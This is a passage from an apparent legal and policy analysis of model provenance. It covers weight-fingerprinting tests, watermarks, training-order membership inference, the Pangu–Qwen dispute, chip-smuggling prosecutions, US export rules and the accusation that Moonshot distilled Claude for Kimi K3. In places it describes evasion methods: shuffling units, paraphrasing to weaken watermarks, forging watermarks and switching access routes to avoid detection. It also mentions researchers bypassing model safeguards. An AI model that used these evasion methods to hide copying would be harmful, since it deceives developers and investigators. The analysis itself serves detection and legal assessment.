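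Calculating very small p-values would take too many shuffles, so the researchers also use a quicker method. They pair each unit in a layer of one model with the most similar unit in the other. In related models, most units pair with the unit in the same position, while in unrelated models the pairing is random. With ten units, a random pairing would put them all in order about once in 3.6 million tries, and each layer of a small Llama model has 11,008 units. The researchers use a standard formula to convert each layer's pairing into a p-value, then combine the p-values from all 32 layers.

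They tried this on 21 models with the same design, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values below about 10^-308, too small for the computer to store. LLaMA and Llama 2, which Meta trained separately, tested as unrelated, with a p-value of 0.60. Further training did not hide a model's origin, even for Llemma, a mathematical model that developers made from Llama 2 in two rounds of further training. Together, those rounds used 37.5 per cent as much text as Llama 2's own training.

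Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data from different random starts and ran four tests at each of four stages. The lowest of the sixteen p-values was 0.027, so the common significance threshold of 0.05 would have wrongly marked the models as related. Chance alone predicts about one such result in sixteen tests, so an accusation should require a far smaller p-value.

A thief can easily defeat the basic test by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't change its answers. The researchers therefore designed a second test. In many language models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone who shuffles one set must shuffle the other the same way or the model stops working properly. The test matches the units of the two models twice, once using each set, and checks whether the two matchings agree. In a shuffled copy, the matchings agree whatever the new order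 is.

This test separated the related pairs from the unrelated ones, and it still worked when the researchers retrained single layers of a model from scratch. Its p-values no longer have a mathematical guarantee, but they were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1 for unrelated pairs, as valid p-values should be.

Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, starts from a different part of the model, the table that holds a list of numbers for each token. The method finds the rotation that best turns one model's table into the other's, and then scores how close that rotation is to a simple reordering of the columns. With *n* columns, a perfect score is *n*. For a score of *c*, Zhang estimates the p-value from

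ln *p* ≤ ln(*n*!) − *c*²/2

where ln is the natural logarithm and *n*! is the number of possible orders. The *n*! term makes the test stricter, to allow for the fact that the method picks the best order out of all of them.

In one experiment, Zhang discarded the 896-column embedding table of a small Qwen model, gave the model a different tokenizer, and trained it further. After 1.6 billion tokens, the score was too low to be meaningful. After 12 billion, it was 326, which gives a p-value of about 10^-20,806. The extra training had made the model's origin easier to detect, probably because the new table had to fit the old layers.

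Other studies also report very few errors. *Training Leaves Traces*, for example, compared seven methods on small models of known ancestry.

| Study | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 210 pairs of models, 69 of them related | Identified all 69 related pairs |
| Zhang | Five methods on LeaFBench, a public benchmark | Only Zhang's method had perfect scores |
| *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) | 45 pairs of small models, 21 of them related | Three methods ranked every related pair above every unrelated one; another scored 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing |
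| Bin Adil and Aamir | 13 models with documented parents, and 107 unrelated pairs | Found all 13 parents and made no false accusations |

These samples are small. A test with no false accusations in 107 attempts could still have an error rate of nearly 3 per cent, which could mean tens of thousands of false accusations if somebody scanned all 2.9 million models on Hugging Face. The methods also differ in what they miss. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had stacked two overlapping sets of layers from a Mistral model, while Zhang could tell which layers they had used.

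Even a tiny p-value can have an innocent explanation. A computer generates a model's random starting weights from a number called a seed, and the same seed and software produce the same weights. Zhang trained four small models, using two seeds and two sets of data. Two models tested as related when they shared a seed and not otherwise, regardless of the text they had learned from. A defendant could therefore blame a shared seed, but an expert could check this by regenerating the starting weights.

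### What outputs can show

Closed developers do not publish their weights, so an accuser can often examine only the answers a rival's model gives. A developer can prepare for this by planting a watermark in its own model's answers. In a common version, the developer's software uses a secret rule to mark part of the vocabulary "green" before each word, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green word. Readers do not notice the difference, but the developer can detect it by counting the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, 200 words of ordinary text should contain about 100 green words, and would contain at least 130 less than once in 50,000 tries.

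A model that trains on enough watermarked text can learn the same preference. A watermark could therefore reveal distillation, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has claimed evidence of this kind against the Chinese model Kimi K3. But Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025) concluded in *SoK* that watermarks were not ready for real use, mainly because they make a model's answers worse. A distiller can also weaken the pattern by paraphrasing the answers before training on them, and an attacker can sometimes forge it. OpenAI developed a watermark for ChatGPT but chose not to use it, partly because users said they might leave.

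Unusual knowledge can also reveal that a model was copied. In 2024 the Chinese developers of MiniCPM, a model that reads images, found that a new model called Llama3-V could recognise rare ancient Chinese characters from their unpublished data. This was stronger evidence than a similar writing style, because a model could not have learned those characters from ordinary web pages. Llama3-V's developers apologised and withdrew it.

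Without such a clue, an investigator can compare how two models behave across many prompts. *TokenPrint* (2026) presents a method that needs only 250 test inputs per model and works even when the models share no weights. Investigators can use it to find models that may be related, then test those more closely.

Similar behaviour is poor evidence of descent by itself. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, which Meta made from Llama 2, answered less like Llama 2 than the unrelated LLaMA did. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues likewise found that separately trained models that learned from similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

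Kuditipudi and colleagues offer a better test, based on the order of a model's training data. Developers usually shuffle the data before training, and a model tends to memorise the later examples slightly better. The original developer can therefore take a sample of its training texts, measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and check whether the later texts score higher. An unrelated model should show no such pattern, even if it was trained on the same texts, because the order was random.

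The researchers tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open research models. In all but six cases, the p-value was about 1 in 100 million or lower. They also tested text alone, without access to the suspect model. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens, while another needed only a few hundred but required the developer to repeat the last part of its training several times, with the data in a different order each time.

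This approach suits a company that suspects a rival of secretly running a fine-tuned copy of its model. The company must have kept a record of the order in which it used its training data, and it needs either the probabilities the rival's model assigns to words or enough of that model's answers to estimate them. It would probably also have to show the training data to an expert for the other side, which some developers would hate to do.

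Distillation is much harder to prove than copying because the new model has its own weights. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no method that compares weights can detect distillation. The remaining evidence is the model's outputs, but these can resemble another model's for an innocent reason. The public web contains a lot of text written by AI models, so a developer who collects web pages in good faith also collects its rivals' answers. A model that identifies itself as ChatGPT may have learned to do so from conversations that users posted online.

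The same problem affects watermarks and traces of training order, since public text can carry them too. A model deliberately trained on millions of a rival's answers should show a stronger trace than one whose developer only collected web pages. To use that difference in court, the accuser would have to test other models trained on web text from the same period and show that the suspect model's trace is unusually strong. Account records that show who requested the answers would usually be more convincing.

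### Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its new model, Pangu Pro, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Both companies had published the models' weights. Pangu Pro is a "mixture of experts" model, which has many versions of some parts of each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. A developer can make such a model from an ordinary one by duplicating those parts and training it further, a process called upcycling.

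Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the group's evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. They calculated the standard deviation of four blocks of weights in every layer, a measure of how widely the numbers in each block are spread. They then plotted these values from the first layer to the last and compared the curves of different models. The correlations between Pangu Pro and Qwen ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927, while most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also gave close matches for known descendants, including a model that Alibaba itself had upcycled.

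Huawei denied the accusation within days, saying it had trained Pangu Pro on its own Ascend chips and had not built it by further training another company's model. It acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences. An anonymous writer who claimed to have worked on Pangu then alleged that colleagues had passed off other companies' models as their own, but outsiders could not check this.

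Critics on GitHub objected that the same method also gave high scores to pairs of models that nobody suspected. This is plausible because the method reduces each block of weights to one number, without checking whether individual weights correspond. The resulting curves have only 48 points each, and neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so two smooth curves can match closely by chance. Yoon and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, and attributed the range to natural variation among models made with similar methods.

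*Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that overall patterns in weight sizes can distinguish models in the same series from models developed independently. These patterns may therefore partly reflect how a developer trains its models, not only whether one model came from another. HonestAGI's method was also one of the four that fell short of perfect scores in Zhang's comparison.

No court or neutral body appears to have decided the matter. Bin Adil and Aamir write that HonestAGI's analysis was taken offline and that no neutral party could repeat the calculations. The claim that no one could repeat them seems too strong, because the weights were public and Zhang included Pangu Pro in a comparison of 25 models. But the 2026 version of Zhang's paper still lists Pangu Pro under "models of unclear origin". HonestAGI's result was a good reason to compare the two models unit by unit, but it was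 too weak to support a public accusation of plagiarism.

Even if HonestAGI was right, Huawei would not have stolen the weights, because Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under a licence that lets anyone modify and sell it, provided they keep the legal notices. Huawei would have done wrong by hiding where its model came from.

### What a court could conclude

American federal judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert's evidence partly by asking whether others have tested the method, how often it is wrong and whether specialists accept it. Comparing weights does well on the first two points, though the field is young. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) points out that investigators have no established technique for analysing many of the traces that AI systems leave.

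A p-value of 1 in 10^308 rules out coincidence but not other explanations, so it is not the probability that the defendant is innocent. The tests do not show which of two models came first, whether both descend from a third, or whether the defendant had permission.

Suppose that Mistral accused a rival of building on the leaked miqu model. A match between the two models would be weak evidence, because the rival could have started from Llama 2, as Mistral did. Mistral would have to subtract Llama 2's weights from those of both models and compare the remaining changes. Separate fine-tuning runs change the weights in almost unrelated directions, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, so a close match between the changes would suggest that the rival built on miqu. Saved versions from different stages of training could then help show which model came first. Staeves and colleagues also recommend that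 investigators look for contracts and usage logs for rented hardware, which could show whether the rival did the training it claims.

The court would also need the right weights. A defendant who runs a closed service could hand over a different model, so a neutral expert should check that the weights produce the same answers as the service. If they do, and the records rule out a shared seed and a lawful common ancestor, a match could prove copying even to the criminal standard. Similar outputs could help persuade a civil court that a company had distilled a rival's model, but they would rarely be enough without account records.

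Proof of descent does not show how much ability a model inherited. In another experiment, Zhang added random noise to the token tables of two models until their scores on a general-knowledge test fell from 50 and 54 per cent to 27 and 26 per cent, where guessing gives 25. The descent test still gave more than 99 per cent of a perfect score. Zhang's models with the same seed also came out as related, though neither had inherited any ability from the other. A distilled model can inherit a great deal of ability without inheriting any weights.

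The proportions of a merge also do not settle the question, because a parent that supplies 30 per cent of the weights may supply nearly all of the merged model's skill at mathematics. The amount of further training does not settle it either. Yoon and colleagues cite Huawei's claim that it trained Pangu Pro on 13 trillion tokens, while Alibaba has reported 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. Pangu Pro uses about 16 billion weights for each token and Qwen2.5-14B about 15 billion. If Huawei did start from Qwen2.5-14B, its own training would therefore have used roughly three-quarters as much computing as Alibaba's. But that training might have added many new abilities or mostly duplicated those Qwen already had.

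The most direct way to find out would be to repeat the defendant's training from a lawful starting model and compare the results. This is affordable for a small fine-tuned model, and a court could reasonably order it. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, the experiment could cost more than the damages in dispute.

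## Smuggled chips and the models trained on them

Comparing weights can show that one model came from another, but a model's weights contain no record of which chips trained it. A developer that uses smuggled chips may have stolen nothing, since it can write its own code, collect its own data and pay full price for the hardware. The wrong is that the chips went to a country that the US government had decided should not have them. US prosecutors have charged people with moving such chips, and US export rules forbid anyone who knows the chips were smuggled from using them. It is much more doubtful that a model trained on them is itself unlawful.

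### The smuggling cases

The largest case involves servers from an American manufacturer widely believed to be Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor they called a "fixer". According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the conspirators had servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent on to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there in a few weeks of spring 2025. To get through a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move the serial-number stickers onto them, while security cameras filmed them.

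Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, as The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reported. Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November, but there appears to have been no verdict by early December. Chang is a fugitive. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* adds that the servers reportedly went to Alibaba through a Thai company, though Alibaba denies receiving banned Nvidia hardware. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which denies knowing about the scheme. Its shareholders have sued the company, alleging that it hid how much it depended on illicit sales.

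American agents have recovered more in a smaller group of cases. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company pleaded guilty to smuggling after buying, or trying to buy, $160.8 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. In a linked case, agents seized more than $30 million of equipment from New Jersey warehouses, where workers had been replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan". Prosecutors did not speculate about how the chips were being used in China, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). They did not need to, because smuggling the chips is a crime whether or not they ever train a model. Even a successful prosecution may therefore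 leave no evidence connecting the chips to a particular model.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips, has not faced charges. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and inspected it in June 2025, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. *The Megaspeed Investigation* (The Legal 500, 2026) notes that the two departments announced no charges in their joint statement of 16 November 2026, although they had charged 17 defendants in six other chip-smuggling investigations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List a week later.

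An investigation published in 2025 claimed that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion of chips into China. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. But Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list six months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the listing. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given it permission.

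The Entity List will make it harder for Megaspeed to get more chips, but it does not take away the chips the company already has or any models that customers have trained on them.

### General Prohibition Ten

American export rules contain a doctrine of taint, General Prohibition Ten, which bars anyone who knows that an item was exported unlawfully from selling, buying, financing, storing, servicing or using it. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind And Replace* (2025) quotes the full list of banned activities, which includes even disposing of the item, so an owner who knows a chip was smuggled can lawfully do almost nothing with it. "Knowledge" covers awareness of a high probability that the export was unlawful, so a data centre cannot protect itself by ignoring suspicious paperwork.

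The boldest use of this rule concerned chips that nobody had smuggled. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS reasoned that Ascend chips were probably designed and made with American software or technology, or with equipment based on it, and that this would have required licences. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) explains that without those licences, anyone who uses the chips commits a further violation, whether or not they are American.

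This rule is based on descent, much like the one Mukherjee and Chang propose for AI models. It starts from a presumption, though, because BIS had not shown which chips lacked which licences. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes the guidance more cautiously, as a warning that using the chips "risks violating" American rules. The guidance has not deterred Chinese developers. DeepSeek and Zhipu, two of the best known, have been working with Huawei to train models on Ascend chips, the American broadcaster VOA reported.

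### Why the taint stops at the chip

Training a model on a smuggled chip is a prohibited use of the chip. But the developer can then copy the finished weights to lawful machines and stop using the smuggled chips. General Prohibition Ten would apply to the weights only if they were themselves an item under American jurisdiction.

That jurisdiction covers items that are in the United States or come from it, and foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. Weights that a Chinese company trains in China fit none of these descriptions, because they contain no part of the chip. That leaves a "foreign direct product" rule, which extends jurisdiction to specified items made abroad with American technology. Commerce has such rules for advanced chips, but it has had only one for weights and never enforced it.

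That was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, set out in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The threshold was 10^26 training operations, according to JD Supra. A companion provision extended American law to certain weights produced abroad with controlled chips. Cloud companies also had a reason to question foreign customers, because a company that helped one train such a model could be aiding a violation if the customer later exported the weights without a licence.

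The provision based its jurisdiction on American technology, so it did not depend on whether the chips had been smuggled. But it would have created a legal link, otherwise missing, between smuggled chips and the models trained on them. If someone moved the weights without the required licence, General Prohibition Ten would have applied to everyone who knowingly used them. The rule still had two large gaps. Its licence requirement covered only exports and transfers, so it would have had little effect on a developer that kept its weights on its own servers. It also exempted published weights, so a developer could have avoided the requirement by publishing them.

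In May 2025, two or three days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, removing both the control on weights and the provision on weights made abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

One restriction on weights remains, but it applies to lawful buyers. In January 2026 BIS began considering licences for sales of H200 chips to China case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to verify that any cloud provider using the chips will not pass on weights trained on them to undisclosed customers without permission. A Chinese cloud company that obtains its chips lawfully therefore accepts limits on its customers' models that it would avoid by buying the same chips on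 the black market, although it would then risk breaking American law. The restriction has probably affected few models so far. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026 but that none had shipped, and Nvidia has since stopped the sales.

### Should a model inherit the taint?

The main argument for extending the taint to models is that people smuggle these chips to train and run them. If the American government punishes only the brokers, the developer keeps its models and can find another broker. American courts can already take more than the chips, because the main export-control statute makes a convicted defendant forfeit property derived from the proceeds of the violation. A prosecutor could try to argue that a model is such property, but would first have to convict the developer. The defendants in the cases above are brokers,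 traders and people connected with a server maker.

The argument against destroying a model trained on smuggled chips is stronger in most cases. A company whose weights were stolen can show that the model is its own work. But somebody paid for the smuggled chips, so neither Nvidia nor the server maker has a better claim to the model than its developer. Similarly, customs officers may seize a smuggled camera, but nobody would expect them to burn a film that a director shot with it.

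The smuggled chips may also have made little difference. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 identical chips, of which 5,000 are smuggled. During training, the chips divide up each batch of data and combine their results to update the weights, so no particular part of the model comes from the smuggled chips. Without them, the same training would take a third longer, perhaps four months instead of three, so the developer gained one month. If it could have lawfully rented 5,000 chips in Malaysia, it gained only what it saved on rent.

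Deleting the whole model would take away far more than the month saved by using smuggled chips. The FTC's "in whole or in part" wording would have the same effect in a case about data. A penalty based on the month saved would be fairer, but it would require the developer's training records, which an American court is unlikely to get from a company in China. Deletion is easier to defend if nearly all the chips were smuggled and the developer had no lawful way to replace them.

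### The letters to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Lawfare describes the directive as the first American export control on an AI model itself. Officials had heard that researchers could bypass the safeguards that stopped people from using the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5.

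The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), points out that Commerce made two new claims, that a model is a controlled item and that letting a foreigner send it questions is an export. The second claim is weaker because Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if it transfers no code or technology, and because the Remote Access Security Act would be unnecessary if Commerce already had this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive. But a thief who copies weights to a foreign server does transfer something, so a court could reject Commerce's view of remote access and still accept that weights are a controlled item.

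If a court did accept this, anyone who later handled stolen American weights could face serious legal liability. A thief who took the weights abroad without a required licence would have violated export controls. General Prohibition Ten would then forbid anyone who knew of the violation to store, host, buy or run the weights, in any country. The government would not have to prove that the weights were a trade secret or that the developer had lost money, and nobody could keep using them by offering to pay a royalty.

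Training a stolen model a little further probably would not free it from American export rules. Foreign products normally come under those rules if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of their value, and most of the value of a lightly modified copy would still be American. A distilled model contains none of the original weights, so the Commerce Department would need something like the abandoned Diffusion Rule to cover it.

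This theory has a gap, however, because Commerce addressed its letters to Anthropic, and a thief would not have received one. An unlicensed transfer by anyone else would break the rules only if a general requirement also applied. One already applies to military intelligence services in China and Russia, which may not receive any item under Commerce's authority without a licence, so a theft on their behalf would break the rules. To cover an ordinary commercial thief, Commerce would probably have to publish a control on a whole class of models. Mayer Brown suggests it could use a temporary category meant for new technologies. But five months after the letters, Commerce removed its only published control on weights.

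### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can train a model by renting chips in Malaysia or Singapore, sending its data there and downloading the finished weights. Until recently this was lawful in many cases, because the chips never went to China and remote use did not count as an export. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models this way, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

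The Megaspeed case shows how much legality depends on a chip's location. Alibaba is reportedly Megaspeed's largest customer. If it used Megaspeed's chips in Southeast Asia, it may have done nothing unlawful. Moving the same chips to China without a licence would have been a crime, but Alibaba could have trained the same model in either place. It is hard to see why the model should be considered tainted only if the chips were in China.

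Commerce now argues that some of these rentals were never lawful. Since 2023 it has required licences for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. In November 2026 it announced that this requirement had always applied when a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing. According to Holland & Knight, Commerce advised companies that had read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. If Commerce is right, General Prohibition Ten could apply to chips that their operators thought they had bought and rented out lawfully.

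The new rule, in force since 19 November, is clearer. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", Commerce's measure of computing power. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 750 H100s would take about ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that the Diffusion Rule used as its threshold, so the new rule covers much smaller projects. Operators cannot avoid it by dividing the chips among linked sites.

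A Chinese company also cannot rent through somebody else. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when a customer from another country trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. If a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, Commerce presumes that the supplier knew of the prohibited use. Computing that companies use only to recommend products or content is exempt if they report it.

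Under guidance that BIS issued on 1 December, some operators who already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, VOA reported. BIS will decide each request individually, so some of this business may continue. Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was already behind schedule in November, and a source told Reuters that the new restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or beyond. Moonshot could also face long delays. These delays may hurt a developer more than a fine would, but the rule does nothing about models that Chinese companies have already trained on rented chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the gap between Chinese and leading American models would probably widen at first, but that a move to Chinese chips could eventually make China's industry harder to restrict.

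### The chip bills

Congress has yet to pass the defence bill that is due to include the three chip measures, Eastland reported.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe an earlier draft as a permanent ban. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, which would give the November rule firmer support in law.
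- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China. Foreign manufacturers would need American permission to service restricted machines already there, but a late change removed an outright ban on servicing them.

The Chip Security Act could do the most to connect smuggled chips with particular models. If a chip regularly reported its location, investigators could show that it was in a certain data centre while a developer was training a model there. A serial number on a sticker proves little if someone can move the sticker with a hair dryer. Nvidia and other companies had objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to track chips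 with its own software.

### Published weights

Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so a model trained on smuggled chips could soon be on thousands of computers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they are public, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Anthropic could switch off Mythos and Fable under the June directive because they ran on servers it controlled, but nobody could have switched off a model that people had already downloaded.

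Advanced chips are the most promising chokepoint because a company needs many of them to offer a large model to millions of customers. The November rule restricts computing for companies based in China and a few other countries, so it does not stop an American or Brazilian company from running a Chinese model on its own lawful chips, even if the developer trained that model on smuggled ones. Export controls can therefore slow the developer's next model and make it harder for the developer to serve customers, but they have little effect on others who use the current one.

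American export rules generally do not cover published software and technology, and it is unclear whether this exemption would apply to a stolen model that a thief posts online. It would be perverse if it did, because the most damaging thing a thief can do with the weights would make them lawful for everyone else to use under the export rules. The Commerce Department could settle the point by limiting the exemption to weights published with the owner's permission. It would then have a basis for acting against websites and cloud companies that knowingly host the stolen model, though it would be unlikely to find every copy.

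## Kimi K3: sanctions threatened over copied outputs and restricted chips

The US government has accused Moonshot AI, a Beijing company with about 300 employees, of copying an American model and using restricted chips. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to publish the weights soon afterwards. Moonshot said only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were better overall. American technology shares fell, and within a week officials in Washington were talking about theft and sanctions.

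### The accusation

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). He added that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the United States does not let Chinese companies buy.

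Kratsios published no evidence and did not explain how the government knew any of this. AI researchers soon complained about that, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to naming evidence when he said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, according to Herald Business' *OpenAI president says it's too early to judge whether Kimi 'distilled' its*. A real watermark could be good evidence of distillation, but Bessent did not say whose watermark it was, how anyone had measured it, or whether K3 was one of the models. OpenAI never used its own watermark, so he may have meant something looser, such as Chinese models that call themselves Claude. He promised to look into it within days or weeks, but the Treasury does not appear to have published any findings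 about watermarks.

The allegation about chips covers two legally distinct acts. If Moonshot had GB300 servers brought into China, somebody broke American export rules. Many companies believed in July that they could lawfully rent chips in Thailand, although the Commerce Department has since said that some such rentals always needed a licence. Kratsios's use of "likely" also suggests that he did not know whether the chips in Thailand had trained K3 or anything else.

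Later reports give more support to the claim that Moonshot rented chips than to the claim that it bought them. In November a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company rents the computing power it trains on and prefers providers outside China, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The Information had just reported that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Neither report establishes which chips trained K3.

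### The denials

Moonshot told National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. The company was denying that distillation explains K3's performance, which is not quite the same as denying that it distilled anything.

China's Commerce Ministry went further in a statement that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. The ministry said that the American accusations had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. CSET points out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that companies in both countries commonly use the technique.

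### Eighteen days of Fable

The ministry's argument about timing is a good one in Fable's case. Anthropic opened Fable to the public on 9 June and switched it off for everyone on 12 June because of the Commerce Department's directive. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a technology site, first reported that Fable had returned on 18 June with nationality checks, then withdrew the claim. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the better source, gives the date as 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls. The public could therefore use Fable for roughly 18 days before K3 came out, about three in June and fifteen in July.

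Moonshot could have collected about 12 million exchanges in 18 days if it had matched the rate alleged of Alibaba, which Anthropic has accused of running 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that 16 million exchanges contain 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, so 12 million would contain more than 110 billion. By comparison, DeepSeek is thought to have used only 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to refine R1, the model that made it famous.

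But Moonshot would also have had to train on the answers, test the result and launch K3 within 37 days of Fable's first release. Fable was switched off for about half of that time, so Moonshot could have collected most of the answers only in the last fifteen days. Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous amount of text, which normally takes months for a model of K3's size, and then refine it in post-training with better examples and practice problems. Unless Moonshot had earlier access to Fable, the answers could have affected only the end of K3's post-training. If Moonshot copied Claude enough to matter, it probably copied mostly older versions. Kratsios would then have been right about which company Moonshot copied but largely wrong about which model.

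### Signs of Claude in K3

The evidence about older versions of Claude is better. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It identified Moonshot partly because details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic has since reported higher figures.

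| When Anthropic reported it | Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | more than 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Before late July 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Several, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI | nearly 200 million |

The September figure is about twelve times the February total, but distillation may not have grown that much. The later figure covers more companies and may include the earlier campaigns, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting distillation. Reuters' account gives no separate number for Moonshot.

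OpenAI took longer to accuse anyone over K3. In July its president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. On 30 September OpenAI alleged that Moonshot had distilled them on a wide scale, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Reuters describes the accusation more narrowly, as one against individuals associated with Moonshot.

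K3's answers also contain clues. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of responses. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a user who put the share at one in ten. It also quotes researchers who noticed that K3's reasoning, like Claude's, tends to end with decisions about formatting. When the researchers asked about the AI bubble, both models rated it less likely to burst if the question concerned an investment in Anthropic.

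The name Claude is weak evidence of copying, because a model can pick it up from the public web. A bias towards Anthropic is harder to pick up by accident, though a model that has learned from any source to identify itself as Claude might develop the bias from that alone.

### How much did distillation contribute?

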